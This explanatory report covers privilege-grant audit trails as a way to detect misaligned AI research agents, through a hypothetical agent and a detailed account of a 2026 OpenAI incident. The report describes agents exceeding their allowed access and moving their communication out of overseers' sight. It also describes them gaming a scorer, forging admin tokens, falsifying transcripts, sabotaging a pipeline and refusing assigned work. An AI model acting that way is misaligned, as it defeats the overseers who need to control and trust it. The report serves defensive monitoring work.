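# Audit trails of privilege grants as evidence for detecting misaligned AI research agents

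## What is an audit trail of privilege grants, and why look there for misalignment?

An audit trail of privilege grants is a record of requests for special access to computer systems, including who asked, what they asked for, what reason they gave, who or what decided, and what access followed. Companies have long kept such records to catch intruders and dishonest employees. AI laboratories have a newer use for them, which is to detect AI agents working against the laboratory. Agents now do a good deal of the programming and research inside these laboratories, and some of the access they need for this work would also let them do serious damage. The hope is that a misaligned agent would have to request access before it could do such damage, and that the request would be visible in the audit trail.

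### What research agents do, and what they need

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) defines agents as identified and authorised software that uses language models to interact with outside resources. A research agent carries out research tasks by itself. It might write an experiment, run it on a computing cluster (a large pool of shared machines), read the results and decide what to try next. Its tools are mostly the ones a human programmer would use. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a command shell, Python, a browser and a package installer among the tools in OpenAI's research environment. Researchers at Anthropic use an unreleased model to write software and automate engineering work, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

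An agent can do much of this from an ordinary account, such as editing files in its own folder and running small jobs. A privilege is permission to do something that an ordinary account does not allow. A research agent may need one to run a large job on the cluster, change the code that trains the next model, or open the detailed results of a safety test. Some tasks require access to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Occasionally, a task requires changing the monitoring settings, which determine which runs the laboratory records and what sets off an alarm.

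An agent is misaligned if it pursues ends, or uses means, that the people responsible for it did not intend and would reject. By this definition, an agent that takes someone else's password is misaligned even if it is only trying to finish its assigned task. Sabotage is deliberate damage to research, safety tests, monitoring or infrastructure, including damage that looks like ordinary work. Anthropic used the term more broadly in its February 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, where it can also cover a model that distorts safety research inadvertently. Exfiltration means moving weights, credentials or other protected data somewhere they do not belong.

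### One request from start to finish

The easiest way to provide privileges is to grant them permanently. Security specialists call this standing privilege and dislike it because the permission remains even when no one needs it. IBM's explainer *What is just-in-time access?* (Badman and Kosinski, 2026) describes the alternative. Under just-in-time access, a person or program gets a privilege on request, for a stated task and a limited time, and then loses it automatically. The method grew out of worry about stolen passwords. Abuse of valid accounts figured in 32% of the incidents that IBM's X-Force security team handled in the previous year, and a stolen account is much less useful to an attacker if it holds no privileges most of the time.

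In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent called Probe-7 to find out when during training a model begins to represent internally that it is being tested rather than talking to a real user. This is a question for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. To answer it, Probe-7 needs a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved partway through training, but its ordinary account doesn't have permission to open checkpoints.

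At 14:02 Probe-7 asks the access broker for permission to read checkpoint 40,000 for two hours. The access broker is the service that receives requests for privileges, applies the rules or asks an approver, issues the credential and records the outcome. Probe-7 also writes a justification, called the stated reason: it will extract activations from layer 20 to train a probe for test awareness. (Activations are the numbers a network computes while it works on an input, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them.) Some systems would not collect a reason written by the agent. Badman and Kosinski explain that for a conventional service account, which is a login that belongs to a program, a policy fixes the justification in advance and the request is just an automated call. A laboratory that treats its agents this way gets the same reason every time, so the reason is useless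 as evidence about any particular request.

The broker then checks that the request comes from Probe-7, usually with a cryptographic token or certificate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates this step, authentication, from authorization, which determines whether the requester may do what it asks. Authentication stops a thief with a stolen password but not a misaligned Probe-7, because Probe-7 is who it claims to be.

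Many brokers then approve routine requests by rule and send sensitive ones to a person. A second model can also review requests. OpenAI's coding tool Codex, for example, has a mode in which another model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs. Access to model weights usually has stricter rules. A security commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists two-party approval for weight access among the company's controls. Probe-7's laboratory has the same rule, so the broker sends the request to the researcher who set the task and a colleague on the security team. Both approve it by 14:08. For emergencies such as an overnight outage, systems often have a "break-glass" path that gives access at once and alerts people while it is in use.

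The broker now issues a credential, in this case a token that only allows reading checkpoint 40,000 and expires at 16:08. (Other systems give temporary access to a shared account and change its password afterwards, or create an account for the task and then delete it.) Probe-7 presents the token to the storage service, loads the checkpoint onto a cluster machine, runs a few thousand prompts through it and saves the activations. If Probe-7 needs another hour after the token expires, it has to submit a new request.

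The broker's entry for this request is a grant record. The audit trail consists of the grant records in order and any records of use that a reviewer can link to them. Reviewers usually make this link with the token's identifier, which also appears wherever Probe-7 presented the token.

### Grants, actions and transcripts

People tend to speak of "the logs" as if there were one set. Probe-7's afternoon leaves several, and different programs write them.

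The broker writes the trail of grants, and the agent supplies only the file, the duration and the stated reason for each request. A reviewer can learn from the trail that Probe-7 could read checkpoint 40,000 between 14:08 and 16:08 and that two named people agreed to this.

The log of actions comes from the systems the agent acts on. The storage service records that someone used the token at 14:11 to read 140 gigabytes, and which machine received the data. The cluster's scheduler records a job, and the operating system may record each command. These entries describe what happened in great detail but don't include the reasons for it.

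The transcript records the instructions, tool calls and tool outputs of one agent run and, if the laboratory keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The software that runs the agent saves the transcript, but the model writes much of it. This makes the transcript the best place to look for a motive, but also the record over which the agent has the most influence.

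The first two kinds of information are easy to confuse because commercial products often bundle them. The platforms that Badman and Kosinski describe log every action in a privileged session alongside the grant. But a laboratory can lose one record and keep the other, and what it can find out afterwards depends on which one it keeps. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes an employee whose AI use went unlogged and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some outdated instructions, the agent launched sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. A grant record might have shown which agent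 had permission to delete what, but it would not have shown what the agent was trying to do.

### The case for looking at grants

Many of the worst things an agent could do require access it does not start with. For example, it needs read access to copy model weights, and control of an alarm's settings to switch the alarm off. Models have sought additional access. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had observed "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal pilot use. According to OpenAI, agents it was testing in late June 2026 obtained administrator credentials for an internal service and created unapproved accounts. In July, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

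Those agents never asked the broker for anything, so no grant record exists, but reconciliation can detect the gap. It checks that every credential in existence matches an approved request, and that every use matches a valid credential. An administrator account with no request behind it fails this check, without anyone having to work out what the agent was thinking.

An audit trail of privilege grants should also leave less to review than full transcripts do. After Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, it searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for similar cases, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. No team of people could read that much, and in routine monitoring the pipeline in the risk report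 passes only about 50 agent runs a week to human reviewers. Requests for privileges ought to be far fewer than actions, since one grant can cover thousands of commands. Probe-7 made a single request for a whole afternoon's work. The smaller volume makes retrospective review (examining records after the event, by sampling, by search or after an alarm) more practical, and it should also help anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of records that depart from a rule or an expected pattern.

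This advantage is not guaranteed, because it comes from how such systems usually work. Badman and Kosinski mention service accounts that request access thousands of times a day. South expects people to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. The trail would then still list every request, but an approver's name on an entry would be very weak evidence that the person had considered it.

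South recommends that services leave access decisions to a separate authorization server instead of each making its own, mainly so that an organisation can manage its policies in one place. This separation also makes the trail better evidence, because the time, the decision, the approvers and the scope of the credential all come from a program that the agent does not run. An agent can write a misleading reason, but it cannot change the recorded time from 14:08 to 13:08 unless it first breaks into the broker or the place where the records are stored. The evidence is stronger still if the trail is tamper-evident, which means that someone can detect a later change or deletion even if nothing prevented it.

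An access broker also has a practical advantage, because it can refuse requests as well as record them. It therefore provides some of both kinds of safeguard that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers under separate headings: monitoring after the fact, and interventions that block an action, such as weight security and code review.

### The case against

A grant shows only what an agent could do. Suppose that Probe-7 had spent the two hours copying the checkpoint to a machine outside the laboratory instead of training its probe. The grant record would still list the same file, reason, approvers and two-hour period. Only the storage and network logs would differ. An approved request can even mislead, because it makes everything that follows look authorised. Surapani and colleagues warn against this inference, pointing out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority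 for a particular action it takes with that token.

The same problem appeared at OpenAI in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Agents there used a shared credential to leave messages for one another on a service meant for distributing software packages. OpenAI had given them the credential, and they exploited no vulnerability to use it this way. A reviewer checking it against the list of approved credentials would have found nothing wrong.

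Worse, an agent can do a good deal of harm without new access. The standard example in Anthropic's risk reports, in February and again in the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, is a model that alters the results of AI safety research. An agent that does safety research can already change those results. In a simulated AI laboratory described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline by replacing the vectors for an ablation (a step meant to remove something from the model) with zeros. It let the run appear successful and admitted the change only when asked directly. An agent with permission to edit the pipeline would need no further privilege to do this, so the trail of grants would contain nothing unusual.

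An agent that does less than its job requires leaves even fewer traces, because it needs no privilege to leave work undone. An August 2026 news item on Webull described a case from Anthropic's disclosures in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task and the human operators did not notice until a manual review three days later.

The trail covers only access controlled by a broker. An agent can use its standing privileges without generating a request. Most nonhuman accounts have more standing privilege than they need, according to Badman and Kosinski, partly because organisations fear that tighter limits will break automated processes.

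Both cases hold for some harms. Grants are most promising for detecting exfiltration of weights and attacks on monitoring, where a laboratory can require the agent to request permission for the dangerous step. They are weakest for detecting quiet sabotage of work the agent was already legitimately doing. How many harms grants can help detect depends partly on how finely the laboratory divides its permissions. Surapani and colleagues argue for a decision at every tool call instead of one broad approval at the start. That would catch more misuse of existing access, but it would produce about as many decisions as actions, so reviewers would no longer have a short list to check. Probe-7's work that afternoon would leave no grant record if it had standing permission to read every checkpoint, but if it had to ask again for each batch of prompts, the two approvers would spend the rest of the day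 approving requests.

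## What must each entry record to be useful later?

The broker writes a grant record before anyone suspects the agent. Months later, long after the agent's run has ended, a reviewer may need details that seemed pointless when the record was written. The table shows the completed fields for Probe-7's request to read checkpoint 40,000, using made-up identifiers.

| Field | Probe-7's entry | Question it answers later |
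|---|---|---|
| Agent instance | probe-7, run 3318 | Whose transcript and actions should a reviewer examine? |
| Model version | research model, build 0611 | Did other agents running on this model ask for similar access? |
| Delegator | The researcher who set the task | Who can confirm that the task was real? |
| Task identifier | T-207, test awareness during training | Did the task need this access? |
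| Privilege and resource | Read, checkpoint 40,000 | What could the agent do that it could not do before? |
| Stated reason | Extract layer 20 activations to train a probe | Does the agent's later activity fit its explanation? |
| Policy version | Weight access rules, version 12 | Was the decision correct under the rules in force that day? |
| Decider | The researcher and a security colleague | Who judged the request? |
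| Decision | Requested 14:02, approved 14:08 | Did the agent get access, and had it failed before? |
| Credential identifier | c-9041 | Which uses belong to this grant? |
| Start and expiry | 14:08 to 16:08 | Did any use fall outside the permitted time? |
| Links to uses | Storage read at 14:11, 140 GB; one cluster job | What did the agent do with the access? |

An agent instance is one run of an agent. A laboratory might have hundreds of copies of Probe-7 working at once, each with its own transcript, so a reviewer could not find the right transcript from the name alone. The model version matters when a laboratory learns that a model misbehaves and wants to see every privilege that agents running on it received. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that requires the version of the agent's software but makes the model optional. This is the wrong way round for detecting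 misalignment, because a laboratory can replace the model without changing the software around it.

A reviewer can check the request against the delegator and the task. If task T-207 had only concerned published benchmark scores, a request for weights would look odd, even if the stated reason sounded sensible. Each entry should also record the policy version, because rules change. If the laboratory introduced two-party approval in August, a reviewer who finds a grant with one approver cannot be sure which rules the broker was applying unless the entry includes the version.

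The trail should show whether a rule, another model or a person made the decision, and it should name each approver separately. In Probe-7's entry, the researcher is both delegator and approver, so only the security colleague gave an independent opinion.

An approval also has to come from the system responsible for issuing grants. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email went to a press address after someone confirmed it in the agent's chat window, but the authorization server, which acts as the broker, had issued no grant for it. The confirmation shows only that the chat software logged a click under a user's account. The firm's policy required a grant, so this email contradicts the claim, provided that the server's log is complete.

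The trail should record refusals as well as approvals. If an agent tried to open the monitoring settings, failed, and tried again under three other tasks, a list of approvals would show none of these attempts. Sharif's format defines codes for refusals, including one for a permission the agent lacks and one for an agent with a revoked identity. It also requires the software to record a refusal before the action would have run, because a log written only afterwards cannot prove that any check could have blocked the action.

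Few existing logs seem to come close to this. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic policy checker. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the checker could only flag risky types of action and could not apply rules that depended on earlier events. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only 6 made clear at which points a person or a policy could stop the agent. Organisations may keep better records than they publish.

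### Who acted for whom

An agent's action usually involves at least two parties, the person who wanted the work done and the agent that did it. South warns that agents often act under their user's identity, so services cannot tell the two apart. If Probe-7 logged in as the researcher, the storage log would show that the researcher read the checkpoint at 14:11, and a reviewer would start by questioning the wrong party.

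A token can name both the agent and whoever it acts for. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software limited access, to agents. The draft is now with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. In the IETF (2026) text, a token's client_id field identifies the agent. If the agent acts for someone else, the sub field identifies that person or system. Probe-7's token would therefore name Probe-7 in client_id and the researcher in sub.

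Two fields are not enough once agents delegate to each other. Suppose Probe-7 passes the running of the prompts to a helper, Probe-7b. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate delegation record for each handover, with the giver, the receiver, the scope and any limits. Here the record would show that Probe-7 gave Probe-7b permission to read checkpoint 40,000 until 15:00. No one may remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain, so a reviewer can start from Probe-7b and work back to the researcher. In the paper's example, a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a non-refundable business-class ticket. Three agents handled the booking, and without linked records the user cannot find out which one went wrong.

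A delegation record also lets a program run a simple check that no agent passes on more authority than it has. If Probe-7b had write access that Probe-7 lacked, something went wrong at the handover, and the program can detect this by comparing their permissions, without using a model to judge. Working out responsibility afterwards from ordinary logs is much harder. Shah and Kathrotia report that on Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods found the responsible step in 14.2% of cases.

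A shared credential does not show which agent used it. If 200 agents hold the same token, the identifier that the storage service records matches 200 runs. The time and the machine may narrow these down, but a reviewer cannot use the credential to identify the responsible agent or clear the others. In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's own log had three. Other people could use the account, so an auditor could not establish that the agent had sent the fourth. The credential that OpenAI's agents shared in May 2026 is weak evidence for the same reason.

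The delegator can be ambiguous too. Laboratories may put one agent in a chat channel where it takes instructions from a whole team, whose members may have different permissions. South found no popular protocol for this arrangement. A broker could at least record whose message led to each request, instead of listing the whole team as the delegator.

### When an agent uses one approval several times

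Suppose Probe-7 has approval to create one temporary storage account. It sends the command and the service creates the account, but the network drops the reply. Probe-7 gets an error and tries again, as ordinary software routinely does. The laboratory now has two accounts but approval for only one.

Resuming an interrupted run can have the same result. After a crash, the harness (the code that runs between calls to the model) may restore the agent to a point just before it created the account. As Shah and Kathrotia explain, removing steps from an agent's history does not undo their effects on the outside world. The restored history contains the approval but no record that the agent used it, so the agent uses it again.

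Reconciliation misses this if it only checks whether each account has an approved request, because both accounts have one. It must also count how many times each approval was used. Shah and Kathrotia's record format includes an identifier for each approval and the number of times the agent has executed it. The harness keeps active approvals and the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify. If the count were stored in the agent's saved state, restoring that state would also reset the count.

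The broker is a natural place to count how many times each approval is used, because it issued the credential and keeps running when an agent restarts. It can also detect when two copies of an agent present the same approval. On the second attempt, it can refuse the request or ask a person, and record what happened. A count of two is weak evidence of misalignment because retries are common, but forty accounts created from one approval would be a reason to read the transcript.

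The broker can count only the uses that are reported to it. The IETF draft lets a service either check a token itself or call back to the issuer. If the storage service checks tokens itself, the broker has a record of issuing the token but no record of its uses until someone collects the storage logs. The draft also describes transaction tokens, which are short-lived credentials that work for one specific transaction and carry a unique identifier. A service that keeps a list of used identifiers can reject a repeat. This would suit account creation, but Probe-7's read token doesn't need it, because the approvers agreed to two hours of reading and a second read of the same file does little extra harm.

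### What the current proposals cover

The proposals for recording this information are still drafts, and the one by Kasselman and colleagues is the furthest along. An IETF working group on the identity of software workloads adopted it, and in September 2026 a new version replaced it under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Adoption means the group is working on the text, but it creates no legal duty.

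In the July version, Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors, one of them from OpenAI, set a minimum of seven items for each audit event:

- the agent's authenticated identity
- the person or system it acts for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the decision
- the time, with an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later revocation or other remedy, with its cause

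This list leaves out the model version, the task, the stated reason, the approvers' names and the expiry time. It also does not require each event to record the policy version, though the draft says elsewhere that policies should have versions.

Zhao also criticises the minimum fields for including the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For Probe-7, the missing argument is the destination. If the grant allowed only the cluster as a destination, a reviewer could compare that with the receiving machine in the storage log, and exfiltration would appear as a mismatch. This would partly answer the objection that a grant shows only what an agent could do.

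Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that careful reading cannot make up for the gap. If two histories leave identical records, but the approvers agreed to the destination in one and never saw it in the other, an auditor who has only the records must reach the same verdict on both. "Supported" would be wrong for one of them, so the auditor can never confirm that the approvers agreed to the destination. As a partial remedy, another draft on the IETF site proposes linking each authorised request to a digest (a short fingerprint) of the request that the software then sent.

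Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture has four types of record. Interaction records hold what users asked for and approved, action records hold what happened at the service, and delegation records hold the handovers. Authorization transition records hold every change in permission, from the initial grant to expiry or revocation. With these, a reviewer could reconstruct what Probe-7 was allowed to do at 15:30. The architecture is an individual draft, so the IETF has not endorsed it, and the field names are still placeholders. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF to form a working group on the subject, and the request still had the status "proposed" at the end of May.

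Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is also an individual draft, with a single author. It is more specific than the other two, down to exact field names and formats, but it has no field for why an agent wants access. An entry can store a hash of the agent's reasoning, a fingerprint computed from the text. The hash could confirm that a saved transcript is the original, but it is useless if nobody saved the transcript.

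Two drafts from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are indirectly related, but they offer little to a laboratory that wants a format for its grant records. According to Zhao, AI 300-1, from July 2026, covers public documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so its templates have no defined field for an approval gate. AI 200-2, from August, is about evaluating AI systems.

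### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. According to Zhao, after an amendment in July 2026, this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Sharif's draft still gives the old date, August 2026.

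Article 12 probably does not apply to Probe-7. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, and studying neural networks inside a laboratory is not a listed use. The Act as adopted in 2024 also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A company that sells the same model to customers might not meet the "solely" condition, but Article 12 would still not apply to its internal agent without a high-risk use. Article 12 therefore leaves laboratories largely free to choose what to record about research agents.

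### The cost of fuller records

Storage is a minor problem if the log covers only grants, but it could become a large one if the log covers every action. Sharif recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per record. At that size, a thousand requests a day would take up 64 megabytes, which is little for a company that stores model weights. If the broker decided on each of ten million daily tool calls, the records could take up 640 gigabytes a day.

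Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Sharif suggests at least twelve months for high-risk systems and six months for others. Six months seems short for sabotage, because damage to a training run in January might show up only in a model released that autumn. Shah and Kathrotia have a better rule for a related problem. They keep any part of an agent's history that feeds into its permanent memory for as long as that memory exists. By the same logic, a laboratory would keep Probe-7's grant record for as long as anyone uses checkpoint 40,000 or anything derived from it.

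Long retention makes the privacy problem worse. The trail contains the names of researchers and approvers, and it shows when they work and how quickly they approve requests. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the identifiers that let an auditor follow a task across services also let others follow the people behind it. Sharif recommends pseudonyms for people who override an agent. A laboratory could do the same for approvers, but it would need a separate, well-protected list matching pseudonyms to people, or the decider field would stop being useful. If someone has a legal right to erasure, Sharif's format replaces the record with a stub that keeps its identifier and time, so a reviewer can still see that a record existed.

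Logs can also leak secrets. An attacker who finds a working token in a log file can use it, so Kasselman and co-authors advise services to log the token's identifier or hash instead. Hashing protects short, predictable values less well. Sharif's format stores the parameters of each tool call as an ordinary hash, but if the only unknown parameter is a checkpoint number, anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, since testing guesses against a keyed hash requires the key. They put the full text that reviewers need, such as tool arguments and transcripts, in an encrypted or access-controlled store.

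The trail would be valuable to a thief even if it contained no working tokens, because it shows which agents can read which weights, who approves their requests and which explanations tend to succeed. A misaligned agent could use the same information. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each audience its own view of the same record, because a full trace may expose sensitive data and a short summary may omit the evidence. An approver might then see only the current request and any requests the agent was recently refused, while an investigator could apply to the broker for time-limited access to the whole trail.

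## What did access records show in the OpenAI incident of 2026?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but agents in the company's research environment had been getting around its access controls since May. OpenAI's technical report dates many of the steps to the minute, so we can ask what an audit trail would have contained at each one. The incident is only an indirect test of using records of privilege grants to detect misaligned agents, because it took place in training runs and evaluations, where agents had no just-in-time system for requesting privileges. There are therefore no stated reasons or approvals to examine.

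### The shared credential

Most of the trouble came from ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server running JFrog's Artifactory. The server could fetch packages from the internet, and many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

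Agents that needed more access had nobody to ask. On May 8, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive files that it could not reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file on the server. On May 12, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The note was very close to an access request, but only other agents were likely to read it. If a broker had received it, OpenAI's staff might have noticed that the task was broken.

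Other agents found the notes and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. The table lists the main steps that followed. "Approved grants" are the entries a broker would have written, and "issued credentials" are the tokens and accounts a server created, with or without approval.

| Date | What agents did | Approved grants | Issued credentials | What people noticed at the time |
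|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Left notes with the shared credential | Use of the package server | One credential for many agents | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May |
| June 26 | Took administrator rights and created two accounts | Nothing | A valid administrator token and two accounts | Network scanning on June 27; an unauthorised account on July 5 |
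| July 9 | Obtained one-year tokens without logging in | Nothing | Tokens with no named holder | No alert reported |
| July 10 to 13 | Used exposed and stolen Hugging Face credentials | Nothing | Nothing at OpenAI; mostly genuine entries at Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16 |
| July 13 | Stole a signing key and forged an administrator token | Nothing | Nothing, because the server did not issue the token | No alert reported |
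| July 19 | Forged another token; created an administrator account | Nothing | The account, but not the token | Unusual identity-related calls |

Neither kind of record would have helped much in May, because OpenAI had approved the credential. Narrower permissions might not have helped either. Agents later built a second message board out of folder names, and they could do this with the minimum permissions needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

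### Two administrator accounts in June

On the evening of June 26, agents exploited a flaw in how the package server renewed tokens to get a token with administrator rights. Within 22 minutes they had used it to create two administrator accounts.

The server had signed the token itself, so the token would have passed a validity check. The two accounts were easy to see, and one, which the agents named karchive7dee-admin, would have appeared in any list of the server's users. But neither account had a matching approval, so reconciling accounts against approvals would have flagged both that same evening, if anyone had done it.

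The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. Network scanning may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. An unapproved administrator account would have been harder to explain that way, because the package server was not one of the test's targets. OpenAI's description of June 27 does not mention the new accounts, so the responders may not have known about them. A list of approvals could have made the most difference here, because when agents are expected to attack things, it is hard to tell from an action alone whether anyone allowed it.

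By June 29, agents were running their own commands on the server. They used it so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The crash triggered an alert on July 5, which led responders to an unauthorised persistent account created almost nine days earlier. (OpenAI's report mentions one such account in its narrative but two in its closing list of events.) The responders also found changes to the server's configuration and scripts that could run commands. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control, and they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

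OpenAI then rebuilt the server, blocked the route the agents had used and removed the shared credential from new runs. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the June 27 responders had identified it eight days earlier.

### The rebuilt server

The repairs held for less than two days. On July 6, within twelve hours of coming online, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. A log of refusals would have contained all three. An attempt succeeded early on July 8, and by that afternoon agents had a new message board.

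The agents no longer needed a credential to write to the server, because it accepted the necessary requests without a login. On July 9, agents also obtained access tokens that were valid for a year and belonged to no named user. Even a quick look through the server's issued tokens should have raised questions about these. The agents also tried to get administrator rights, but failed at first.

The board then grew very quickly. METR estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used it between July 8 and July 13, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

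The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This was still misalignment, but a reviewer looking for an agent with a grudge against its laboratory would have been looking for the wrong motive.

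### Other people's credentials

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The credentials gave write access to the platform, and any agent that read the board could use them. No delegation record linked the agent that found a credential to the agents that used it. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, collected more credentials from inside the company and downloaded four private code repositories.

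A search for credentials without approvals would have been much less useful here than in June. OpenAI had not issued the 14 credentials, so they would not have appeared in its records. Hugging Face had issued them properly to real users, so its records would have shown nothing wrong until someone noticed the users were behaving strangely.

Agents occasionally asked for access. On May 26, some of them requested access to two Hugging Face datasets whose owners control who can read them. Agents were using other people's exposed tokens that evening, so the requests may well have arrived under the name of someone who knew nothing about them. In July, an agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner and asked the other agents to consent or veto. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reply, which rejected the email as social engineering (manipulating a person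 to get access).

One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, reasoning that "GO authorization" had arrived, although no person had authorised anything. If a laboratory filled in the approval field of its grant records from agents' messages to each other, this break-in could have been recorded as approved.

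### A forged token and the alert of July 19

On July 13, agents broke into the rebuilt package server and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens, which let them make such tokens themselves. They had used a similar method against Hugging Face the day before, when they forged a token to download a private file.

The forgery on July 13 would have left a different gap from the one in June. On June 26 the server had issued a token that nobody approved, so the token could appear in a list of issued credentials. The forged token would have appeared only when an agent used it, because the server never issued it. Only the second half of reconciliation, which matches uses to credentials, could have found it. It could have done so half an hour later, when agents used the token to list the server's users, groups and permissions, but OpenAI's account mentions no alert that day.

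The part of the package server that issued tokens was the closest thing to an access broker in this environment, and agents defeated it once in June and again in July to get administrator tokens. A real broker would presumably be better protected, but agents with these abilities might attack it too.

The stolen key still worked six days later, on July 19. Agents in a separate evaluation, running on a different unreleased model, found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of the server's storage that anyone could read, and used it to forge a new administrator token. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC about unusual identity-related calls from roles connected to the package server. This alert was about the use of access itself, while the June alert had been about network traffic and the July 5 alert had followed a crash.

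The alert led to the discovery of the whole incident, but the response took several hours. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They had also taken over the machine that hosted the package server and created another administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 on July 20.

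In the first hours of that day, they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI's timeline gives a creation date for only one account after the server's rebuild, so it is unclear how long most of the 22 had existed. Agents had regained administrator control on July 13, so some of the accounts could have existed for nearly a week.

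On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. The match suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack, as did other details, including the name of OpenAI's package server in Hugging Face's records.

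### Missing records and missed warnings

OpenAI's records had gaps. Neither the shared credential nor the anonymous tokens identified an agent, and there was no list of approved privileges to compare with the server's accounts. OpenAI also seems to have had trouble working out where the research model was running. By July 23 it believed it had shut down every run involving that family of models, but on July 29 it found another version still in use. Recording the model version for each run would have made this search easier.

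Still, much evidence existed. OpenAI could later tell to the minute when the June accounts were created, so some record must have survived. The company also had transcripts, although METR found that some agents had falsified parts of theirs. OpenAI was already monitoring the chain of thought in many training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

More detailed records might not have led people to act on the warnings, because they already had enough information to be worried. In late May, an internal team saw agents on the message board and on the internet. On June 27, responders understood that agents were communicating and moving through the network, but the run continued. On July 5, responders knew that someone had taken administrator control, but evaluations restarted two days later.

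A fixed rule that an unapproved administrator account stops the run until someone explains it might have changed what happened. With that rule set in advance, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge how serious the situation was, which they got wrong on June 27. The rule would have worked only if someone was checking the accounts, and it would have done nothing about the message board in May.

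### OpenAI's explanation and changes

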